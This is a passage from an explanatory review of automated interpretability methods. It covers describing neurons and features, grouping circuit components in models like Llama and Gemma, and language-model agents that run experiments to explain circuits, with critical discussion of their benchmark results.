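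*DUNE* (2026) instead splits each neuron into subunits. In one layer of a small Gemma model, it divided a neuron that responds to both web styling and conversational prose into 24 subunits, some of which have a clear theme, such as music releases or sports scores. The drawback is that the descriptions are of these subunits, not of the model's own neurons.

How often this is necessary may depend on the model's design. Many large models now use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many MLP blocks. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee) found that neurons in these blocks are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary MLP blocks, and that the difference grows as the model uses a smaller share of its blocks for each token.

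### Making new inputs to test a description

A simulator predicts how a neuron would respond to existing text. Researchers can also create new inputs that fit the description and measure the neuron's response directly. Image generators make this easy for vision networks.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) also uses this test to guide the search. It keeps a list of scored concepts for each neuron, starting with ten category names from the image collection ImageNet. Llama 3.1 8B reads the list and proposes a new concept. If "strawberry" and "cherry" both score well, it might try "red fruit". An image generator makes five pictures of the new concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a broader concept that covers the top three, and the procedure returns the highest-scoring concept. One neuron's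 label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting" during the search. The procedure requires no training and no access to the vision network beyond the neuron's activations.

On a benchmark that checks whether a neuron responds more to generated images of its concept than to other images, the method scored 0.95 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It beat three rival methods on all six networks tested. However, the benchmark is very close to what the method optimises. On a different test, which correlates the neuron's activations on images with how well each image matches the label, one rival did better on both networks trained to recognise places. Unlike correlation, average activation also doesn't penalise a description for what it leaves out, so if a neuron responds equally to all red fruit, "strawberry" scores as well as "red fruit". The final broadening step helps only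 if the broader concept scores higher.

*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to real brains, describing 643 neurons from V1, an early visual area in macaque monkeys, and V4, a later one. The researchers used "digital twins", networks trained to predict each neuron's recorded responses to images. For each neuron, the twin ranked 1.2 million images by predicted response, and a language model read detailed captions of the top 15 and wrote a hypothesis about what activates the neuron. For neurons with enough baseline activity, it did the same with the bottom 15 to describe what suppresses them. An image generator then produced new pictures from each hypothesis, and a program shifted, rotated and resized them to suit the neuron.

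For 96.1% of neurons in V4, the best new picture drove the response above the 95th percentile of the neuron's predicted responses to ordinary images. Random images that received the same adjustments did so for only 8.8% of neurons. The descriptions therefore contain information about what excites these cells. The descriptions for V1 also recovered its well-known preference for edges at particular angles, although the prompts contained no neuroscience. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked almost as well in V4 but much worse in V1, where they succeeded for 56.6% of neurons, against 23.5% with random images. Lad and colleagues suggest that features as basic as those in V1 may be hard to put into words.

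All of these tests ran on the twins, so they don't show that the living neurons would respond the same way. And a picture that excites a neuron shows that the description includes something the neuron responds to, but the description may leave out other things the neuron responds to.

### Describing the effect on the output

Even when these methods work well, they describe what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does in the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could cause the model to capitalize the next word, or it could count sentences, and its simulation score would be the same either way. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-2 XL descriptions by intervening on the neurons, and found that even the neurons with the most confident descriptions had little or no causal effect on the concepts named.

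One solution is to base the description on what the component does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* proposes two ways to do this. The cheaper one, VocabProj, takes the vector $\mathbf v$ that the component adds to the residual stream when active and treats it as if it were the whole stream at the end of the model:

$$\mathbf w = W_U \, \text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf v)$$

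LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. The result is one number per token in the vocabulary. The explainer reads the 50 tokens with the highest numbers and the 50 with the lowest, then writes a description. This method needs no input text, but it ignores what later layers do with the component's output.

The other method, TokenChange, includes those layers. It runs the model on 32 random passages, runs it again with the component fixed at a high activation, and averages the change in each token's logit. The explainer then describes the tokens whose logits changed most.

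The paper uses two tests to compare both with descriptions based on top-activating texts. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the component and five that should not, and the description passes if the first group has the higher average activation. In the output test, the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think" with the component amplified, then with each of two random components amplified instead. A judge model must pick the set of continuations that matches the description, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

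Descriptions based on inputs did better than those based on outputs on the input test and worse on the output test, often by a wide margin. But success rates on the output test were modest, reaching only about 45% to 50% for components in MLP blocks, which include neurons, compared with about 66% for features of the residual stream. One neuron may change the output too little for its effect to show up in a few short passages. VocabProj also did worse in early layers, where much of the computation is still to come. Neither method can easily describe a component whose effect isn't naturally expressed in words, such as one that tracks position.

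*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) applies the same approach to models that take images as input. It gives the model a blank white picture, adds a feature's vector to the activations of the model's vision component, and asks the model to explain the image. Because the picture is blank, the explanation must come from the feature or from the model's guesswork.

Input and output evidence often complement each other. Among 100 sparse autoencoder features whose descriptions passed both tests, the two kinds of description were similar for 41. For another 23, each described part of the feature. One feature, for example, is active on text about business and competition and promotes words related to war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone.

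Procedures for circuits combine the evidence in different ways. Patel and colleagues tell their explainer to treat the activating texts as the primary evidence and to count output tokens only when they show a clear and consistent pattern. Arora and colleagues, in *ADAG*, use separate prompts to describe what activates a neuron and which continuations it contributes to. Some evidence supports keeping the two descriptions separate. In the comparison of input-based and output-based descriptions, placing them side by side gave the best results on the output test, while asking a language model to merge them into one summary made the results worse on both tests.

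## How do many components become one account?

Even after pruning, the circuit behind Llama's answer to the Dallas question had 257 neurons, too many for a readable account unless they are grouped. Ameisen and colleagues grouped components by hand. Three newer procedures automate the grouping and differ mainly in what they compare: ADAG compares gradients on the prompts under study, Patel and colleagues' pipeline compares written descriptions, and probe prompting compares responses to a few specially written prompts. Researchers have tested all three on questions about state capitals, where earlier work by hand suggests what a good account looks like.

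### Profiling each neuron

ADAG traces a circuit, computes a profile for each neuron, groups neurons with similar profiles, and then describes the groups.

The tracing uses RelP, the simplified backward pass that freezes some of the model's nonlinear steps. ADAG scores each neuron and also gives each link between neurons a weight. The weight is the source neuron's activation times the gradient of the target neuron's activation with respect to the source's. The calculation excludes paths through any MLP block between the two neurons, so the weight measures only the source's direct influence on the target.

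The profile records which words in the prompt drive a neuron and which answers the neuron affects. For a neuron with activation $f(x)$ on prompt $x$, let $x_i$ be the vector that represents token $i$ as it enters the model, and let $z_j$ be the logit of candidate answer $j$. The profile consists of two lists:

$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \text{Contrib}_j = f(x)\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial f}$$

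Each score in a neuron's input and output lists is a value multiplied by a gradient, as in the attributions used to find the circuit. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on the Dallas prompt. Its input list might be 3 for "Dallas", 0.8 for "state" and 0.2 for "capital", so "Dallas" accounts for most of the activation. Its output list might be +0.6 for "Austin", +0.3 for "Texas" and −0.1 for "Oklahoma".

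People who group components by hand usually look at the tokens on which a component is active and the tokens it promotes directly. Arora and colleagues argue that this misses influence over longer distances. To measure it, they took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found the 20 web texts that activated each one most. The eight preceding tokens could explain the activations well only in the first three layers. They also found that, more than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position in the text.

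The profiles leave out the start-of-text marker because it receives most of the attribution in later layers. The team suspects this happens because many attention heads put a lot of weight on the first position by default.

### Sorting the profiles

To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input lists and, separately, of their output lists. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly opposed. ADAG replaces negative similarities with zero, then takes the harmonic mean of the two numbers:

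$$s = \frac{2\, s_{\text{in}}\, s_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}}$$

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high:

| Input similarity | Output similarity | Harmonic mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.20 |

The last row could describe two neurons that both depend on "Dallas", one that raises "Austin" and one that lowers it. Under an ordinary mean, they still count as slightly similar. If they were grouped together, their effects would partly cancel in the group's average profile, and a description based on that average might miss both. Ablating the group would also remove two opposing effects at once.

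ADAG then averages $s$ over the prompts on which both neurons survived pruning. If two neurons survived together on only one prompt, their similarity comes from that prompt alone.

ADAG sorts the neurons into groups using spectral clustering, which treats the similarities between neurons as links in a network and looks for a way to divide it by cutting only weak links. It uses a normalised version, which adjusts for how strongly each neuron connects to all the others. A person chooses the number of groups, which was 64 for the capitals questions and 256 for addition.

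Arora and colleagues tested variants of this stage on the capitals questions, using three measures. Unevenness is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their average. The silhouette score measures how much closer neurons are to their own group than to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. The last measure is the share of pairs within a group whose effects on the answers have opposite signs throughout. With 64 groups, the results included:

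| Method | Unevenness | Silhouette | Opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised (ADAG) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean with negative results set to zero, normalised | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, not normalised | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| *k*-means on the two lists joined together | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

Normalisation matters more here than the harmonic mean. With normalisation, an ordinary mean does almost as well as the harmonic mean, but the harmonic mean leaves many opposed pairs if normalisation is removed. This is probably because the unnormalised version splits off a few weakly connected neurons at a time and leaves the rest in one very large, mixed group.

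A silhouette score of 0.19 is also low, so many neurons would fit almost as well in a neighbouring group. Because the score is calculated from the same profiles as the clustering, it can't show whether those profiles capture the differences that matter.

### Describing the groups

For each group, ADAG averages the members' profiles and passes the result to an explainer and a simulator, as in work on single neurons. On the input side, it uses the models that Choi and colleagues trained. The explainer writes a description from the prompts, with the most influential tokens highlighted, and the simulator predicts each token's attribution from that description.

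On the output side, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompts with their candidate answers, each scored from −10 (strongly suppressed) to 10 (strongly promoted), and writes a description. The same model then predicts the scores, given only the description, prompts and candidates. ADAG generates several descriptions of each type and keeps the one that leads to predictions most correlated with the real values. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the two selected descriptions into a label of one to three words, writing "not[…]" around the label if the group suppresses something.

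The team compared these descriptions with human ones on eight groups that Arora and colleagues had made by hand for the Dallas circuit in their earlier paper on neuron circuits. An expert described each group from the same evidence the explainer received, and the simulators scored both sets of descriptions.

| | Expert's mean score | Machine's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of inputs | 0.779 | 0.774 |
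| Descriptions of outputs | 0.648 | 0.812 |

On inputs, the machine scored higher on four of the eight groups. The expert scored higher on the other four, which included all three "say" groups. The expert's biggest lead was on "say Austin", with 0.665 to the machine's 0.437. On outputs, the machine scored higher on seven groups and tied with the expert on "say Austin".

However, the machine's entry for each group was the best of 20 attempts, and the same simulator chose and scored it. The paper reports no such selection for the expert. Going from 5 attempts to 20 noticeably raised the machine's scores on inputs, so the near-tie there probably overstates how well the machine did against the expert. Its lead on outputs is large enough that some of it may be real, but a fair test would give both sides the same number of attempts and score the best ones with a different simulator from the one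 that chose them.

### What happens when the groups are ablated

Arora and colleagues then ran ADAG from start to finish on the capitals questions, without the hand-made groups. For the Dallas question, they set each of 25 groups to zero in turn and recorded the model's most likely answers. Four of the groups stand out:

| Group set to zero | Probability of "Austin" | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
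| None | 96.5% | |
| "Dallas Texas" | 52.7% | "Oklahoma" (22.1%), "Atlanta" (11.8%) |
| "capital city first token" | at most 0.2% | "Texas" (93.4%) |
| "capital city initiation" | 87.9% | "Texas" (9.3%) |
| "not[southern capitals]" | 98.4% | "Texas" (1.2%) |

These changes fit the labels. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, the model often outputs the wrong place, and without a group that suppresses southern capitals, "Austin" becomes slightly more likely. Removing any one of the other 21 groups changed the probability of "Austin" by less than 2.5 percentage points.

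The "Dallas Texas" group also shows a weakness in the profiles. The hand-made version had separate groups for Dallas and Texas, and the claim that the model works out the state first depends on that separation. ADAG combined the two, and none of the other 24 labels is specific to Texas. This may be because a profile records only how a neuron relates to the input and the output. A "Texas" neuron gets its activation from the word "Dallas" and raises "Austin", and so can a "Dallas" neuron one step earlier. Their profiles could be nearly identical even if one drives the other. The links from the tracing stage might distinguish them, but the clustering doesn't use those links. Ablating the combined group would lower "Austin" whether the model goes through Texas or relies on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

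The results for other states are less clear. On the question whose answer is Sacramento, zeroing the group labelled "Los Angeles California" leaves the correct answer at 89.1%, only about four points lower than most other ablations do. The label may be part of the problem, because the paper's list of group descriptions calls the same group "state tokens". On the question about Georgia, the model usually answers with the state's name rather than its capital. Removing the "Georgia Savannah" group cuts "Atlanta" to 5.5%, compared with about 24% to 44% after most other ablations.

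Some of the descriptions behind the labels are also poor. The input description for the Dallas group includes "hard drinks" and Virginia Beach, and another description opens with the non-word "mustacheardownloader". Arora and colleagues call the labels accurate, which seems too generous.

They repeated the test with Qwen3 32B, a larger open model, and found a cleaner circuit. Ablating its "Austin Dallas capital" group reduced "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%. But ablating a group labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced it to 1.0%. The team describes this second group as a broad one for capitals, so its label was much too narrow.

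Addition was harder. ADAG traced circuits for 10,000 two-digit sums in Llama and produced groups with labels such as "sums near 42" and "correct even operand sums". The labels are partly accurate, but the "sums near 42" group is also active when the sum is near 140. For 18 + 24, removing the "correct even operand sums" group raises the combined probability of the odd answers 41 and 43 from near zero to 4.3%. However, zeroing or doubling any one group still leaves "42" as the top answer. Several groups may partly duplicate each other, like the redundant neurons that Shilov and colleagues found.

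### Asking a language model to sort descriptions

Patel and colleagues wanted the simplest method that would work. Their pipeline uses transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and gives every writing and sorting task to GPT-5 mini. For each feature, GPT-5 mini reads five texts that activate it, along with the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and writes a short description. The sorting has three phases:

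1. GPT-5 mini reads descriptions of the 50 most influential features, together with the prompt and the model's top three predictions, and proposes named groups.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, assigning each to an existing group, leaving it out or, rarely, creating a new group.
3. It reviews the result, merging equivalent groups, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

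The detailed instructions tell GPT-5 mini not to create groups for grammar or punctuation, to limit names to five words, and to separate features that promote a word from features that represent the concept. They also tell it to preserve intermediate reasoning steps and possible rival answers, such as neighbouring states. Processing a graph costs about $0.05 if it has 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 if it has 585.

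The researchers wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, to test whether the pipeline finds intermediate steps. The pipeline produced a group for the correct state or country on 97 of them. On two others, the relevant features were present but the pipeline failed to group them, and on the last, the pruned graph had no such features. Setting these groups to zero inside the model generally lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling them raised it, including on prompts that the model had originally got wrong.

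The task probably suited the pipeline, because the pipeline's instructions favour specific place names and GPT-5 mini can presumably already link Dallas to Texas. But that link alone doesn't identify which features affect the answer, so the interventions are good evidence that the groups contain components that do. The pipeline also avoids ADAG's problem of combining the city with the state, because its descriptions come from general text, where features for Dallas and Texas are active on different words.

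For comparison with human work, Patel and colleagues took 15 graphs that people had already annotated. They had a language model write a description of each group, then gave the model two tests. In one, it was given ten feature descriptions and had to pick the only one whose feature belonged to the group. In the other, it was given ten texts and had to pick the five that activated members of the group.

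| Grouping | Correct feature found | Correct texts found | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Pipeline, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | |

The text test is the fairer of the two, and on it the pipeline and the human annotators are about equal. The feature test favours the pipeline because it uses the same machine-written descriptions that the pipeline sorted, whereas people also considered the surrounding graph. The wrong options also help the pipeline because they come from features outside any group. When the pipeline sorts every feature, these are the ones it has already rejected as irrelevant, which may be why its score rises from about 82% with the top 200 features to 93.4% with all of them.

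High scores on these tests don't guarantee a useful explanation. The team showed this with about 200 addition prompts. Earlier work had found that models add numbers along two parallel routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. The pipeline made 1,885 groups for these prompts, but a language model judged that only 12 described any arithmetic mechanism. About 65% described symbols on the page, such as a particular digit or the plus sign. For 60 + 90, one group was about "plus" in the sense of "at least". On a sample of 20 graphs from these prompts, the groups still scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test. Both tests measure whether a group's members belong together, so a group of features for the digit 4 can easily pass without explaining how the model adds.

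ADAG found more relevant groups for addition, probably because it studied the neurons on thousands of sums rather than on general text. But the two studies also used different models and components, which may explain part of the difference.

The pipeline also works less well on neurons than on transcoder features. On the capitals prompts, it placed 60.2% of the features in a group but only 21.6% of the neurons. For a question about Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the features but none among the neurons. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't represent a clean concept. Alternatively, a neuron's strongest activations in general text may be a poor guide to what it does on a particular prompt.

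### Grouping by response to test prompts

Probe prompting addresses that mismatch by testing every component on prompts related to the original one. Birardi (2025) introduced the method in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, and a 2026 revision with Gonçalo Paulo tested it more thoroughly. Like Patel and colleagues, they studied a version of Gemma 2 2B, but they used features from a cross-layer transcoder, which can contribute to several layers.

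The procedure starts with the 200 to 700 most influential features in an attribution graph. A language model lists the concepts likely to be involved and writes four or five test prompts about them. For a question about Wilmington, Delaware, these include "The capital city of Delaware is Dover" and "A state in the United States is Delaware". The program measures where each feature is active in these prompts and uses fixed rules to assign it one of four roles:

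- **A specific word.** The feature is most active on the same word almost every time, such as "iPhone".
- **A concept.** The feature responds to related words. One responds to "Edward", "Hopper" and parts of the title of Hopper's painting *Nighthawks*.
- **A relationship.** The feature is active across much of the sentence, without a clear peak.
- **An output.** The feature is in layer 7 or later and is most active on words like "is", just before the answer.

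The program names each feature after the word it responds to or precedes, then groups features that share a role and a name. Every assignment can be traced to a particular rule, unlike one made by a language model's judgement. The thresholds come from trial and error on a few circuits, but moving any of the four main thresholds by 10% changes the role of at most 1.5% of features. The rules also rely on a list of 87 English function words, and the method failed on a French prompt until Birardi added French function words.

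Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to swap one answer for another. On the prompt about the state containing Fort Wayne, for example, they suppressed the groups for Indiana and Indianapolis and activated groups found on a Minnesota prompt. The swap counted as a success if "Saint Paul" appeared in the model's continuation. Across 2,450 pairs of states, 72.8% of swaps succeeded, compared with 0.7% for random sets with the same number of features in each layer.

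The 72.8% is a best case because it counts a pair as a success if any of several combinations of groups and strengths works. With every group and one fixed strength, about 31% of pairs succeeded. But the random features were also tried at several strengths, so the gap between the groups and chance is convincing. Results varied by subject, from 77.8% for book authors to 18.9% for painters' first names.

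Swapping some groups and not others gives useful evidence about intermediate steps. For prompts such as "The author of the book featuring Holden Caulfield is", changing only the groups for the book produced the new author in 63.3% of pairs. Changing only the character did so in 8.9%, and changing only the author in 10.0%. If the model went straight from character to author, the book groups should have had little effect. The evidence is weaker for capitals, where changing only the state worked in 24.1% of pairs. (Some features in a "book" or "state" group may also promote the answer directly, which would weaken the argument.)

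The Dallas question allowed a direct comparison with human work because a public annotation of its graph already existed. Birardi and Paulo started from each of the other 49 states and tried to make the model answer "Austin".

| Features activated for Dallas | Successful starting states | Average number of features per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 96.5 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 | 4.0 |
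| 100 most influential features, ungrouped | 6 of 49 | 100 |
| Human groups with shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 3.4 |

The most informative control is the one with shuffled labels. It uses the same 22 features as the human groups but assigns them to the wrong concepts, and the swaps never worked. So the grouping matters as well as the choice of features. The automatic groups worked about as often as the human ones but used roughly 24 times as many features, which suggests that people had found a much more compact set.

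Some failures show where the names are too broad. In an attempted swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model output Hutchinson instead of the capital, Topeka. The "Kansas" group apparently represented cities in Kansas more generally. The tests covered only two-step factual questions in one model, and Birardi and Paulo say the method doesn't yet identify the full mechanism.

### From groups to an algorithm

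All three procedures produce labelled groups that a reader can place on a graph, but none writes out the algorithm that connects them. In the Dallas example, when Arora and colleagues removed the "Dallas Texas" group, the main alternatives were "Atlanta", which is a capital, and "Oklahoma", which may be the start of "Oklahoma City". The model still seemed to be producing capitals, but sometimes for the wrong state. When they removed the "capital city first token" group, it answered "Texas", which is the right state but not a capital. A reader could conclude that one group determines the state, another makes the answer a capital, and later components combine the two. That explanation makes predictions about other cities, but ADAG doesn't write it, so the reader has to pick out two informative ablations from 25 and work out what they mean together.

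The links also don't show how the groups work together. Positive links from a "Texas" group and a "capital" group to a "say Austin" group could mean that the model needs both, or that either would be enough. Telling these apart requires removing each group separately and then both together. When the model adds numbers, groups for even sums and for sums near 42 suggest that it narrows down the answer in several ways, but the graph doesn't show how it combines them.

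The sorting step of Patel and colleagues uses even less information, because GPT-5 mini doesn't receive a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its links to other features. It can't determine from the descriptions alone whether "Texas" comes before "say Austin" or the two act in parallel. People who trace circuits by hand often start from the answer and work backwards, testing a guess about each step before moving to an earlier one.

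## Do agents that run experiments explain circuits better?

Most procedures for describing components collect the same kinds of evidence for each one, then give it to a language model to interpret. The model can't gather more evidence. A person studying an attention head that seems to copy names might try a sentence with three names, or one about companies instead of people, and use the result to choose what to try next. An interpretability agent is a language model that also chooses each experiment based on earlier results.

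*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version on over 2,000 functions with known rules. The agent could run a function on any input but couldn't see its code. One function returns the capital of any country, except in South America, where it returns "undefined". The agent can find this exception only if it tries a South American country, such as Peru. The best agent did better than methods that couldn't choose their own inputs, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Descriptions tended to capture the general rule and miss local details. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) applied the idea to parts of vision models. Its agent, MAIA, could create and edit images, find the images that activate a component most, and summarise the results.

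### An agent for published circuits

The agent that Haklay and colleagues built works on language models and starts from a circuit that researchers have already found. For each component, Claude Opus 4.1 receives 20 prompts and has four tools:

- **Logit lens.** Converts a component's output into token scores, much as VocabProj does.
- **Attention patterns.** Shows how much weight an attention head puts on each earlier token.
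- **Activation patching.** Swaps in a component's output from another prompt.
- **Token positions.** Numbers the tokens in a prompt so that the agent can aim the other tools at the right place.

The agent starts with logit lens and attention results for ten of the prompts. In each round, it analyses the latest results, proposes several hypotheses and chooses the next experiments, stating a purpose for each. It can write its own prompts, and its instructions require it to use patching. It stops when it submits a final description. Claude then groups the components by their descriptions and evidence, one token position at a time, without running more experiments.

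In one run, the agent studied a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, part of the circuit that chooses between Mary and John after "John gave a drink to". The initial results showed the head attending mostly to the person who wasn't giving anything. The agent hypothesised, among other things, that the head finds the recipient of a gift, finds whoever isn't acting, or just picks names at certain positions. To distinguish between these, it tried other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), reversed the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head promotes the names of people who aren't acting, but not of companies. This is close to the published account, in which the head copies the recipient's name. The agent also wrote that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", a claim none of its experiments had tested.

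To see whether choosing experiments helped, the team gave the same model the results of a fixed set instead. This single-pass baseline used all the tools on ten of the prompts, with ten randomly chosen prompts for patching, and the model wrote its description without asking for more. Both systems then tackled six circuits from earlier studies:

| What the model must do | Model | Components in the circuit | Groups in the original study |
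|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient of a gift | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Give an end year later than the start year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLP blocks | 2 |
| Finish a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recall the colour of an object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recall which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

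The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds per component. A judge model, GPT-5, then assigned each description to one of the groups in the original study. The agent did about as well as the single-pass baseline, and neither consistently matched the experts.

This could mean that choosing experiments adds little, but the scoring method would make a benefit hard to detect. The judge only has to pick the nearest of two to seven published descriptions, so a rough description can score as well as a precise one. In the circuit for years, one group consists of all the MLP blocks and the other of all the heads, so a description would only need to distinguish "compares numbers" from "reads the start year". Haklay and colleagues similarly note that comparing final answers gives no credit for testing whether a hypothesis holds on new prompts. Claude may also have recalled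 some of the published findings, which would help both systems.

### Circuits with a known answer

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used small transformers that researchers had built to follow known programs, instead of the published circuits. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 circuits with 163 components (120 MLP blocks and 43 attention heads).

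These transformers come from two earlier projects, Tracr and InterpBench. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so each step in the program corresponds to a known component. Compiled weights look nothing like trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on an ordinary model. InterpBench therefore trains a new transformer to behave like the compiled one, even under intervention. Copying a component's activation from one input to another should affect the new model's output in the same way as the matching change in the compiled model. The training also penalises any contribution from components outside the circuit. The new model has more natural weights and a map from each component to its step in the program.

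For example, one program computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". Given c, x, a, it should return 0, 1/2, 1/3. Its first step marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, giving 0, 1, 0. The second step averages the marks up to each position, so at the third letter it computes $(0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/3$. In the trained transformer, the first layer's MLP block marks the letters and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks.

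Khan and colleagues used the programs to write a short description of each component by hand, and gave each one of five tags:

| Tag | What the component does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Detects a property of one token | 15 MLP blocks |
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position | 72 MLP blocks |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | 33 MLP blocks |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for instance by counting | 32 heads |
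| Router | Moves information from one position to another | 11 heads |

### Observing, guessing and testing

Their agent, HyVE, also receives the circuit in advance, along with examples of the task's inputs and outputs. Working on one component at a time, it first writes and runs code to observe the component without changing anything, then proposes a hypothesis, and finally designs and runs an intervention to test it. If the test fails, it tries another hypothesis, up to three in total. If none passes, it keeps the last one as a tentative answer. It sees the list of tags only after finishing every component, and then assigns them. It also describes what the whole circuit does.

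For the first component of the "x" program, HyVE found that the MLP block's outputs were nearly identical for every letter except "x", which produced a very different output. It correctly guessed that the block detects "x". To test this, it replaced the block's output at an "x" with the output for another letter, then did the reverse. The model's predictions changed almost exactly as they would have if the letter itself had changed.

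The attention head was harder to describe. One description had it attending mostly to positions with an "x", but it attends equally to every position so far. For c, x, a, equal weights give the right answer of 1/3, while putting half the weight on the "x" and a quarter on each of the other letters would give 1/2. One proposed test was to replace the head's output with its average and see whether the predictions got worse. They should get worse under both descriptions, so the test couldn't show which was right, but comparing the attention weights directly would have.

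Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models:

| Model | Tags correct | Description quality | Tasks correct | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | **0.79** | 0.58 | 0.75 | **0.93** |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | **0.59** | **0.83** | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

Two judge models scored the descriptions of components and tasks, and the lower score counted. A component's description earned full, half or no credit. People who scored a sample of the same answers mostly agreed with the judges.

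The tag scores are less impressive than they look. Each tag applies only to MLP blocks or only to heads, so calling every MLP block a mapper and every head an aggregator would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 0.64. Qwen's score is barely higher. Task accuracy is also a lenient measure, because the agent sees examples of the task and is told to trust them if they conflict with its account of the components. An agent can work out from the examples that a circuit computes the fraction of "x"s without knowing how the circuit does it. Description quality is the best measure of the three, and the top score of 0.59 shows that agents still get much of the detail wrong, even in circuits that average two components.

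### Which stages help, and where runs fail

The team then removed either the observation stage or the testing stage. Task accuracy fell for every model:

| Model | Full HyVE | Without observation | Without testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Removing the tests also lowered description quality by 0.06 to 0.07 for Claude and Gemini, and by 0.01 for the other two. The gains from testing are useful but modest, and the smallest may be noise, since repeated runs of the full system on a subset of 31 tasks varied by up to about five percentage points in task accuracy. Khan and colleagues argue that testing is necessary anyway, because a lucky guess isn't a mechanistic explanation.

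Tests might help more if the agents carried them out better. On a sample of 17 components, the three commercial models nearly always proposed hypotheses that followed from their observations, and the problems usually came in later steps. Human raters scored each test plan from 0 to 2 according to whether it would test the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. The raters often disagreed about individual plans, so these figures are rough. In one weak plan, the hypothesis was that an MLP block detects spam by combining information from earlier words, but the test didn't check whether earlier words mattered. The block actually only checks each word against a list.

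GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but nearly half its code failed. Common errors included arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions and positions that were off by one because of the start-of-text marker. As a result, GPT-5.4 left more components without a supported hypothesis than the other two commercial models did. Claude left the fewest, but its plans were weaker, so some of its hypotheses may have passed only because the tests were easy.

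Much of HyVE's value seems to come from making the agent run experiments. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same Claude model and information as HyVE but no required stages. It ran a causal intervention in 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and worked out the task from the examples without loading the transformer in 4. Overall it did slightly worse than HyVE, matching its task accuracy of 0.767 but producing worse tags and component descriptions.

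### A circuit in Llama

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that a model had learned in training. Earlier research had found that when Llama 3 8B completes sums of the form "A+B+C=", a small set of attention heads carries the three numbers to the last token. The team selected ten components and worked out their roles by hand, using interventions on 99 sums. Five are heads that carry numbers, and one is an MLP block that helps with the calculation. The other four only look important. For example, the logit lens shows the correct sum among the top five tokens for the last MLP block on 57% of prompts, but deleting that block lowers the model's accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

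| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

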